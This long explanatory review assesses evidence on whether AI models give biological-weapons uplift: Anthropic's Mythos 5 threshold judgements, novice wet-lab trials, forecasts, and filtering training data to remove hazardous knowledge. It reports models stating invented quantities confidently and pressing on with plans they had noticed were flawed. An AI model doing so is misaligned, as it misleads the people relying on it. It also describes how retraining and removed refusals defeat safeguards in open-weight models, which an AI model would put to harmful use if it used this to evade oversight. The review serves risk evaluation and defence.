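In a more open-ended trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to devise plans for a catastrophic biological attack. The graders did not consider any plan both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. In several cases, the model developed a participant's unworkable idea at length without pointing out the flaw. Specialists who tested the model separately did better, and most produced plans they judged to have only narrow gaps. Most rated the model as a meaningful time-saver for an expert, two as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and none as comparable to a world-leading one. Several said it seemed most helpful in the areas they knew least about, but one warned that this might be an illusion, since people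 are bad at spotting errors outside their own field.

### How Anthropic judged Mythos 5

Anthropic's next major model, Mythos 5, was harder to classify. The company has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the company treats several of its models as having reached it. The higher threshold covers new weapons with the potential for catastrophic harm, and a model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of recruiting rare experts.

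Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell just short of the higher threshold, but could probably speed up an expert team's work on a new biological weapon and materially improve its chances of success. The strongest evidence came from a peaceful exercise in which six biologists, each working with a person skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to design a strategy for protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

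This result would be expected if the model had made up for the generalists' lack of specialist knowledge. But if the six teams were equally good, two generalist teams would still take the first two places by luck one time in five. Equality would itself be striking, because specialists ought to have an advantage in their own field. All six teams had Mythos 5, so the exercise can't show how the generalists would have done with only the web. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools, but this figure, like GAO's "weeks or months", is a judgement and was not measured.

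Two other kinds of evidence supported the same conclusion. Mythos 5 was better than earlier models at predicting which modified versions of a harmless virus, of a kind used in gene therapy, would assemble properly, and misleading data from the testers did not reduce its performance. Outside experts described it as the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it did work they would normally have taken to a consultant.

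The results were weaker in trials of weapons planning. Five teams, each with a biologist, a person with operational experience and a skilled user of language models, planned a biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. In a chemical trial, seven chemists with the model did significantly better than three with only the internet, but the model made arithmetical errors and stated invented quantities as confidently as ones it had looked up. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below the threshold mainly because the model rarely produced ideas that experts considered new and because it showed poor judgement, sometimes carrying out a plan after noticing that the plan was flawed. The company also noted that nobody had tested the model's designs in a laboratory.

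In the spring, Anthropic defined the threshold as the ability to "significantly help" such teams. It admitted that, on a very literal reading, many models already did this simply by making people more productive, and said it would probably revise the policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an updated threshold for new weapons among the changes. The newer wording is more precise, but it also allows a model to improve a weapons programme's chances without crossing the threshold, which is how Anthropic describes Mythos 5.

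In this case the line did not determine what Anthropic did. It released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with filters that block advanced biology, and kept the unfiltered version for approved users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defends the filters by saying that the model could give a malicious actor significant uplift, including capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". The trials alone do not support a claim that strong, because most of them had no internet-only group, or a tiny one. The claim is still a reasonable basis for caution, since a company that waits for a conclusive trial may learn the answer too late. Anthropic also acknowledged that a sophisticated, determined state would have a significant chance of getting the unfiltered model, for example by stealing its weights.

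### Criticism of the later assessment

In September 2026, Anthropic again judged, with some uncertainty, that its model, Mythos 5.1, fell short of the higher threshold. Outside reviewers agreed with the conclusion but objected that it relied on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten in some exercises and only three for chemical weapons. They also criticised Anthropic for not asking any outside organisation to check its conclusions about chemical and biological risk before release, although it had done so for some other risks.

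These criticisms seem fair. When most of the evidence is expert opinion, a reader needs to know that other experts would have reached a similar view, and three people are too few to show that. An outside assessor with access to the unpublished results could check the company's reasoning without making dangerous details public.

The reviewers also suspected that one automated test, which involves designing genetic sequences, understated what the model could do. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of computing and a limit on how much text it could process. The reviewers estimated that the humans' resources cost two to ten times as much as the model's. Anthropic's earlier results lend some support to the reviewers' suspicion. Mythos 5 improved on most measures when Anthropic gave it a larger budget and a set of previous attempts to learn from, but because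 both changed at once, the results don't show how much the budget alone would have helped.

In November Anthropic released the next version under the same arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same model, but the public gets it with biology safeguards and approved organisations can apply to use it without them.

### Tests that models have outgrown

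Human trials matter so much partly because the cheaper alternative, testing the model on its own, is no longer informative. Many developers give a model SecureBio's question sets before releasing it. Mythos 5 scored 56% on the virology test, against 22% for experts. Open-weight models have also outscored experts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares thirteen of them on SecureBio's questions about human pathogens. All thirteen scored between 48% and 61%, and 31% is enough to beat the typical expert.

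Once every model scores above the human mark, the test can no longer show which ones are safe to release. Small changes in a score don't mean much either. On one of the longer virology tests, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, slightly below Mythos Preview's 0.81. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that left out details the marking scheme gave credit for.

The open-weight scores matter for interpreting the Scale AI study. Its participants used models from mid-2025, which averaged 41% on their version of the pathogen questions. Anyone can now download a model that scores higher, although the questions are not identical and a novice may not get the model's best work out of it.

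### Comparing one model with another

Before releasing its open-weight model Beam in November 2026, Reflection AI ran its own planning trial. It recruited twenty people who had not studied science or engineering and had at most an undergraduate education. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, without knowing which they had. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, with only their assigned model to help. The trial had no internet-only group.

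Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6, but one person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI called the difference a slight safety advantage for Beam, noted that it was not statistically significant, and concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift.

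There was no internet-only group, but since a score can't fall below zero, people with only the web could not have averaged much less than the Beam group did. On this task, at least, Beam gave these ten people almost no help beyond what the web would have given them.

But if one novice in ten gets much of the way and the rest get nowhere, a government would worry more about that one than about the average. If a tenth of novices could score as highly as that one participant, whichever model they used, a group of ten would contain no such person about 35% of the time. The Beam group could therefore easily have missed one by chance. Twenty people are too few to show that such high scores are rare, or that Beam produces fewer of them than Kimi K3 does.

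Part of the gap between the two groups may reflect Beam's refusals rather than limits in its knowledge. In a separate test, Beam refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 36%. Reflection AI does not mention removing Beam's refusals in its account of the trial. RAND faced the same ambiguity in 2024, but it matters more here because users of an open-weight model can remove its refusals.

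Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 makes sense because nobody could withdraw Kimi K3, and an attacker would still have had it if Reflection AI had held Beam back. Anthropic instead measured the uplift from Mythos Preview relative to tools available in 2023. That comparison shows how much AI has improved since then, but not how much one more release would add.

Kimi K3 may itself be a large step up from web search, and a trial that uses it as the baseline would not detect that. Reflection AI rated Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited", which it defines as no material change relative to comparable open-weight models. Such a rating could miss risk that builds up gradually from one model to the next. Comparing the quality of two models' plans also leaves out how easily people can run the models. Reflection AI advertises that Beam needs three to four times less computing power than many models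 of its class, which helps honest users but might also let more people run a capable model.

One trial could make both comparisons. A third group with only web access would show how much Kimi K3 already helps, and the existing two groups would show whether Beam adds to that help. The trial would need many more than twenty people, particularly if its purpose is to find the rare novice who succeeds.

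## Does the chatbot advantage carry over to laboratory work?

The planning trials measured what people could write, but carrying out a plan also takes practical skill. Zhang and colleagues found a large advantage on written biology tasks (an odds ratio of 4.16), but other researchers did not find the same large advantage when they tested beginners in a laboratory.

### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes the largest public trial of this kind, which Active Site, a research non-profit in Massachusetts, ran between June and August 2025. Active Site randomly assigned 76 people to an internet-only group and 77 to a group that also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before learning which group they were in.

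About four in five participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Half came from biological subjects, so many already knew some biology.

There were 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all. Participants had five tasks: handling small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. The staff told them what to achieve, but they had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The main measure was how many participants completed the three middle tasks, which together stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

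Active Site registered this measure before the trial began, and the scientists who judged the samples did not know which group each came from. Twenty-five people dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as not finishing. Four people in the internet-only group admitted to using AI tools occasionally, but excluding them did not change any conclusion. The trial was designed much more carefully than most of the planning trials.

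### What nine successes can rule out

Four of the 77 people with models finished the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The success rate was slightly lower with models (risk ratio 0.79), but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half.

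With so few successes, chance strongly affects the ratio. If two more people with models had finished, it would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. The improvement would have been significant under the trial's own test only if at least 13 people with models had finished, compared with the five who finished without them.

When Active Site chose the size of the trial, it assumed that about 19% of the internet-only group and 40% of the model group would finish, but the actual rates were lower. At the success rate observed in the internet-only group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

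The difference in percentage points is more informative. Its 95% interval runs from 9.9 points worse with models to 6.9 points better, so the models of 2025 are unlikely to have helped more than about seven extra novices in every hundred complete the sequence. Many people had expected a bigger effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome before it was known: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without models and 27% with them. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%.

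The median forecaster predicted that the success rate would rise from 12% to 27%. That gain of 15 points is well outside the trial's interval for the difference, but the ratio of 2.25 is inside its interval for the ratio. The forecasters were therefore wrong about how many extra novices would succeed, though they might have been right about how much the models multiply a novice's chances. For example, this trial can't exclude a doubling from 6% to 12%.

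### Signs of help along the way

More people succeeded at the individual tasks, so the results for those are somewhat easier to interpret:

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
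| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1. The clearest result was for cell culture (growing cells), where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. This difference was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended regularly, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (P = 0.025).

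There are three reasons to be cautious about that second figure. The researchers used one-sided tests, which check only for a benefit from models and so make one easier to find. They also tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests. And attendance may have depended partly on how well people were doing, so the comparison among regular attenders is no longer purely random. Still, people with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average and typically needed three attempts instead of four, which makes a real but modest benefit more believable.

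The researchers then combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that a chatbot multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end matches that of the main result by coincidence. For the core sequence, the model's estimate is 1.32, although the raw ratio was 0.79. The estimate is higher because the model treats the effects on different tasks as related, so better results on the other tasks raise it. This assumption is reasonable, but a reader who doubts it should put more weight on the raw counts.

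The researchers also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The model group was ahead at every step except the last step of the DNA task. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a group that starts well tends to stay ahead. After accounting for this, the researchers estimated the probability that models helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. People with models were also more likely to start a task, which could matter for someone working alone.

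Participants with and without models both named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second week and the last, those with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them increasingly believed that models would have helped.

### Two smaller studies

Before Active Site published its results, Los Alamos National Laboratory ran the same kind of comparison with ten of its own employees, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory. The study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), compared five employees who had internet access with five who also had ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model. The task, which is routine in research, was to get harmless bacteria to make a particular protein. It took three days, and anyone who failed could try once more.

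On the first try, one of the five people with only the internet completed all three days, compared with three of the five with ChatGPT. After the second try, three people in the internet group and four in the ChatGPT group had done so. A laboratory test then confirmed the protein for two people in the internet group and three in the ChatGPT group.

If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one on the first try would still favour it about a quarter of the time. Experts also gave hints to participants who got stuck, so the totals don't show what either group could have done without that help. Romero-Severson and colleagues called the study a pilot and concluded that future studies should concentrate on how AI helps or hinders people instead of aiming for statistical significance. That advice is sensible for a study of ten people, but less so for a government that needs to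 know how large the effect is to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

The UK AI Security Institute made a more alarming claim. Its internal studies found that novices with a language model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. A wet lab is a laboratory for physical experiments. But some of Active Site's novices succeeded at hard tasks without a model, so this finding alone doesn't show that the model helped. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* lists the institute's work among earlier laboratory studies that were small, short or both.

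### Tacit knowledge

One explanation for the gap between written tests and laboratory work is tacit knowledge. *The Making of a Biosafety Officer*, in Issues in Science and Technology, traces the term to the philosopher Michael Polanyi and describes its author picking up such knowledge "here and there" over nearly three decades. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* counts muscle memory and sense memory, which laboratory workers learn from mentors, as tacit knowledge.

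A bread recipe, for example, can say to knead the dough until it is smooth and elastic, but a beginner doesn't know what that feels like and may stop too early. A chatbot can describe the feeling at greater length, which helps a little, but ten minutes beside a baker would help much more. If laboratory work is mostly like this, better text will not turn a novice into a competent biologist.

The popularity of YouTube in Active Site's trial fits this explanation, since a video shows how somebody moves and what the result should look like. It also fits the argument by Revill and Jefferson, who study biological weapons, that information technology has partly eroded the barrier of tacit knowledge. But both groups could watch videos. Whatever skill they learned that way also raised the internet-only group's success rate, so it doesn't count as uplift from a chatbot.

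The results for cell culture are harder to explain this way. Experts had expected it to be difficult for novices because it depends on keeping everything sterile and judging the health of cells by eye, skills people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. The models helped least with assembling DNA, even though part of that task is choosing the right pieces on a computer, which takes no manual skill.

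### Wrong answers

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026 by researchers at SecureBio and RAND, examines what went wrong there. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a fourth colleague reviewed the conversations and laboratory notebooks of the participants who had access to models. In the original analysis, 56 of these participants had requested the right materials for the DNA task but only 12 had finished it, so about four in five appeared to have failed at the laboratory work itself.

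According to the notebooks, however, many of the 56 had requested several sets of materials, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Others had the right materials but chose an unsuitable method. On their last attempt, only 29 people used a combination that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, which is 41%, about twice the 21% found by counting all 56.

That 41% probably overestimates how well novices do once they have the right instructions. People who chose correctly may have been more careful or capable in general, and some of the others might have failed at the bench anyway, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. But the recount shows that many participants failed before practical skill could matter, and the transcripts show that the models often gave them bad advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* had already reported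 a sign of this, since people with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without, but were no quicker to submit a correct one.

While the Los Alamos researchers were designing their pilot, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Switching to o1 seemed to fix the problem, but its users complained that reading its long answers slowed the work down.

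Better models should raise novices' success rate if novices fail mainly because the model is wrong, but may not help much if they fail mainly because they lack practical skill. Both problems probably contributed, and they interact, because someone with laboratory experience would know that there is no red button and would also notice some of the model's less obvious mistakes.

### Would newer models do better?

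Active Site's result may be out of date. Four new leading models came out while the trial was still running, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and employs one of the trial's senior researchers. Participants did get some of the new models, but GPT-5 arrived only in the sixth week and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they handle badly written questions better. This is good evidence that a trial today would find more uplift than the 2025 trial did. It doesn't show how much more, because people who get past one obstacle may be stopped by another.

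Searches in early December 2026 found no published laboratory trial in which people used 2026 models. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as yet to be done. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published the same day as their work, tests newer models on 100 routine laboratory tasks that require interpreting raw experimental data. But it tests the models alone, so it can't show how much they would help a beginner do laboratory work.

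Without a new trial, we have only forecasts. Parry and colleagues showed their forecasters the 2025 results and asked about a repeat with 2026 models. The median prediction was that 7% of people with access to models would finish the core sequence, rising to 11% in 2030. These predictions are hard to rely on. The same forecasters' earlier predictions were far too high, and their new ones may be too low because they had just seen a result lower than they expected. They also made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many of the failures began with a wrong choice of materials.

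### Did the novices use the models badly?

A second objection is that the participants didn't use the models as well as they could have. Two in five never uploaded an image, although sending a photograph is an easy way to ask whether cells look healthy. Some hardly used the models. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in written tests, where models often did better alone than novices did with the models' help.

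If the main problem were that people used the models poorly, heavy users should have done much better than light users. In cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check, neither how much people used the models nor how many images they uploaded predicted success. But the estimate for heavy use is compatible with anything from a moderate disadvantage to a large benefit. Struggling participants may also have asked the models for more help, which would hide any benefit.

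Whether poor use of the chatbots counts as a flaw depends on the trial's purpose. An estimate of what typical beginners would have achieved in 2025 should include the participants' bad habits, because real beginners have them too. A government worried about the most dangerous person in a thousand should not assume that this person would take a four-hour course and then fail to use the camera. METR points out that other people may also spend months building tools that make a model easier to use. The trial is therefore a better guide to the average novice than to the worst case, and its authors warn against using it to judge the worst case.

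### Novices or experts?

Some critics think novices are the wrong people to study. Experts ask better questions and notice more mistakes, so they may get useful help from a model long before a beginner does. If so, a trial of novices would reveal the danger too late. Two past cases give some support to this view. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had trained scientists, and US investigators concluded that a government biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

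The argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would commit mass murder with a biological weapon if they could, regardless of education. In a country of 300 million people, that is 300 people. If 200,000 of the country's people have doctorates in biology, the expected number among them is 0.2. On these invented figures, the general public contains 1,500 times as many potential attackers as the biologists do.

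But the risk depends on each person's chance of success as well as on the number of people. The novices would be the larger danger only if an expert's chance were less than 1,500 times theirs. That is surely true for a simple weapon, but it may well be false for a difficult biological one, where a novice's chance could be practically zero. A chatbot that doubled that chance would add almost no risk, far less than one that doubled an expert's chance from 1% to 2%. Novices become the greater concern once a model can give them a real chance of success, and there was little sign that the models of mid-2025 could.

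People with some training may matter more than either specialists or beginners. Specialists already know much of what a chatbot could say, while beginners can't tell which parts of it are wrong. Someone with a biology degree and a few specific gaps in their knowledge could benefit from the answers and check many of them. In Anthropic's planning trials, several of the experts found the model most helpful in the areas they knew least about, which tentatively supports this idea.

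Laboratory trials have not tested this idea, and the same searches found no published trial of trained biologists at the bench. Such a trial would be difficult to run because, as METR explains, experts are harder to recruit than novices, success is harder to define when the work is new, and more dangerous research needs stricter oversight. Experts also differ from one another far more than novices do, so two small groups could easily be unequal from the start. Researchers could reduce that problem by having each expert work both with and without a model, as Zhang and colleagues did with some of their novices.

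Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (September 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that scientists use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory than elsewhere. This limited evidence from ordinary research suggests that the gap between desk work and laboratory work isn't only a problem for beginners.

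### Is eight weeks enough?

A determined attacker could spend years on a project, while Active Site's participants had 156 hours and weren't allowed to study at home. With more time, more people in both groups would presumably have finished, but it is less clear how the gap between the groups would have changed. The people with models had got further through most of the steps and might have turned that lead into more completed tasks, or the others might have caught up. In the Los Alamos pilot, a second attempt narrowed the gap from two people to one. If a chatbot mainly makes people faster, its advantage will look largest when time is short.

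The trial was also easier than making a real biological weapon. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory with the materials already there, and nobody tried to stop them. They practised the tasks separately and never had to join them into one project, and the virus they made was simpler to produce than many dangerous ones. Finishing the sequence therefore did not show that a person could make a biological weapon, with or without a chatbot.

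Repeating the trial is still useful, because a change in the result would be informative even if the tasks are only a stand-in. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a repeat in which 25% of people with models succeeded and only 5% of those without. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The actual 2025 results had lowered it from 0.3% to 0.2%.

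Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says that the organisation intends to repeat and refine the study. The first study cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, whereas a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR therefore suggests running large trials about twice a year and using quicker tests in between. If a trial shows that a released model is more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can tighten the safeguards, unless the model is open-weight.

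## Can dangerous knowledge be kept out of a model by controlling its training data?

Filtering hazardous documents out of the training data matters most for open-weight models, whose developers have few other lasting controls. Companies that keep their models on their own servers also have a reason to filter, because a user who gets past a filtered model's refusals should get less information about weapons from it.

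### How filtering works

To filter training data, a developer defines what counts as hazardous, scores each document by that definition, and removes the ones that score too high. The developer then trains a model on what remains and tests it on both hazardous and ordinary subjects.

Dangerous knowledge is difficult to define because the same facts about a virus can help somebody design a vaccine or a weapon. If the knowledge is classified, a government also can't show developers without security clearance what to filter out. Some researchers test filtering on harmless knowledge instead. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of small language models while leaving in the rest of biology. Medical knowledge is closely connected to the rest of biology, in much the same way that weapons knowledge is.

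Training collections are so large that scoring each document must take little computing. For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute used a keyword list to clear more than 90% of documents, and built a small language model to judge the rest. Running the small model took less than 1% as much computing as training the main one.

A method for scoring documents can do well in tests and still fail to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes six such methods built at Anthropic. The researchers had no labelled documents to test them on, so they had a language model write some. The method that did best on these was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so they combined it with a cheaper one. The model they then trained on the filtered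 data did slightly better on hazardous questions than a model trained with no filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. If so, a developer can't be confident in a filter without the expense of training a model on the filtered data.

Removing a page from a search index leaves it open to anyone with the address. Filtering training data also leaves the page online, but filtering is based on the text rather than the address, so a good filter also catches copies on other sites. Knowing the address doesn't help anyone retrieve the missing text from the model's weights. Removal from an index is easier to correct, because a search engine can index the page again, while a developer who has filtered too much has to do more training.

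### How much harmless science a filter removes

Every filter misses some hazardous documents and removes some harmless ones, the false positives. Suppose that a collection of 100 million documents includes 100,000 hazardous ones and 2 million harmless ones about biology. The filter catches 95% of the hazardous documents and never touches anything outside biology. The effect on biology then depends on the false-positive rate (all the figures are invented):

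| False-positive rate in biology | Hazardous documents removed | Harmless documents removed | Harmless share of all removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95,000 | 20,000 | 17% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 200,000 | 68% |
| 30% | 95,000 | 600,000 | 86% |

Harmless biology documents outnumber hazardous ones by twenty to one, so even with a 10% false-positive rate, most of what the filter removes is harmless. At a 30% rate, the filter removes nearly a third of the harmless biology but less than 1% of the whole collection, so a developer who reports only the share of the whole collection makes the loss look trivial.

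Real filters remove a lot of harmless text along with the hazardous. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the hazardous material, but only 44% of what it removed was hazardous, and it removed over 8% of the training data. A developer can raise the score at which the filter removes a document, which keeps more harmless text but also more hazardous text. When Chen and colleagues filtered too aggressively, the main loss was in chemistry and biology.

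Filters can also save more harmless text by removing smaller pieces. If a long article on farming contains two sentences about disease, a filter that works on whole documents must keep or discard the entire article. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads. For the same reduction in medical ability, their models lost less ability in biology than models trained with whole documents removed.

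### What the experiments found

The models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models had the same design and amount of training as the unfiltered baseline. The stronger filter skipped the second check and removed every document with enough keywords, about 8.4% of the main collection.

The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. The original test had a serious flaw, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model judged each answer separately, so it couldn't compare them.

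On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the baseline, as intended, but circuit breaking lowered scores further. Developers apply this method after the main training to disrupt how a model processes hazardous text. The filtered models showed no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, but the researchers warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

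Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect. Filtering reduced a medium-sized model's accuracy on questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because they count only the points above the 25% expected from guessing, which fell from 8.7 to 5.8. The calculation is reasonable, but the unfiltered model scored so close to guessing that the filter had little knowledge to remove. At this setting, the filtered model did not score significantly lower on any of the harmless tests, although mathematics results varied between settings.

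Rathi and Radford trained models of several sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest ones trained on filtered data scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Filtering tokens slightly reduced their knowledge of biology and had no noticeable effect on less closely related subjects. An unfiltered model would need only about one seven-thousandth of the normal training computation to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with token filtering, and about one thirtieth to match the largest one trained with document filtering.

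The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, which is encouraging for filtering larger ones. But even 6.9 billion parameters is small by current standards. All of these tests also measured whether a model knew or could predict certain text. Unlike the uplift trials, they didn't measure whether it would help a person do anything.

Filtering seems to suit precise facts better than general behaviour, because a technical answer depends on facts that may appear in only a few documents, while a model can be rude without any specific knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* discusses earlier work in which removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to push into bad behaviour, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to such behaviour to avoid it.

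A filtered model might also fail to recognise a dangerous question and so not refuse it. Rathi and Radford tested this by teaching their models to refuse medical questions. Models trained with medical tokens removed learned to refuse them about twice as reliably as the unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary questions. Models trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

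Much less is known about filtering at the companies with the strongest models. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had filtered its open-weight model's training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". But Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work, partly because of competition and copyright concerns.

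This secrecy also matters because, as *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out, the same filters can suppress any information that whoever controls them dislikes. A censor who changes public data can even influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. This is a good reason for developers to publish the categories they remove and their test results, though not a reason to leave weapons information in. They can publish both without releasing the removed documents.

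### Resistance to retraining

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so its safeguards have to survive retraining. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually don't, because they tend to hide knowledge without removing it. According to *Deep Ignorance*, a few hundred steps of retraining or fewer can consistently undo them.

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as the other methods withstood. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking. Honest users often retrain models on their own material, so a safeguard they could undo by accident would be of little use.

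Rathi and Radford found a similar advantage. For their largest models, reversing the strongest form of token filtering took 13 times as much text as reversing a leading method of "unlearning", which is meant to erase knowledge from a finished model. Chen and colleagues left the question for future work.

Still, *Deep Ignorance* says 300 million tokens is not a large amount in absolute terms. It says suitable text would probably be harder to obtain than computing power, and that the harmless collection used in the study, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to produce. Nobody has measured how much harder it would be to assemble a dangerous collection. If the paper is right, filtering protects best against people who don't already have the missing information, and the protection depends partly on whether others publish it.

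### When the model can read what it missed

Filtering controls what a model remembers, but a chatbot can also use text that it reads while answering. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. A filtered model did well when it was given the abstract with the question, because it had still learned from its other training data how to read and reason. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so it complements filtering. However, no combination of methods withstood every attack tested.

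A user might paste text that was filtered out of the training data into the prompt, or the chatbot might find it through web search. *Deep Ignorance* argues that the chatbot then gives little extra help, because the person could have used the search tool directly. This argument is convincing when one page holds the whole answer, but less convincing when the information is scattered, because the main advantage of a chatbot over search is that it can combine sources, and a filtered model can still do that.

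Filtering the training data may help a little even when a chatbot can search the web, because a model with no knowledge of a subject may not search for the right things. None of these experiments tested how well a filtered model searches for the information it lacks. Until one does, developers whose chatbots can search the web will still need to screen what the chatbots retrieve and what they answer.

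A company could also make use of this weakness by training one filtered model and giving only approved users a version connected to a restricted library. A vaccine researcher could then get help without the public model storing the same facts.

Anthropic has studied another way to serve both groups, in experiments with the company AE Studio. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with a fixed set of abilities. In the experiments, researchers set aside part of a model for each sensitive subject and let only that part learn from text about that subject. They could then delete the part or keep it for approved users. With four subjects, one round of training gave 16 possible versions of the model.

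Across seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting part of the model worked about as well as filtering the training data, and the resulting models resisted retraining about as well. *Beyond Data Filtering* proposes a similar method and reports that it handles mislabelled documents better. Anthropic has not used its own method in any Claude product, and it acknowledges that some hazardous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method, including filtering, to separate them cleanly.

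### When the model can work it out

A model might also infer a missing fact from the documents that remain. In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-3.5 identified Paris from its distances to other cities. When asked to name the hidden cities, the model was right 56% of the time on average. It also did better than chance at choosing a food eaten in each city, even when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. To do this, it first had to work out which country the city was in.

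In another task, the researchers trained the model on the inputs and outputs of simple arithmetic rules, such as "add 14", one pair at a time. The model could often write down the rule, though it failed on some of the more complicated ones.

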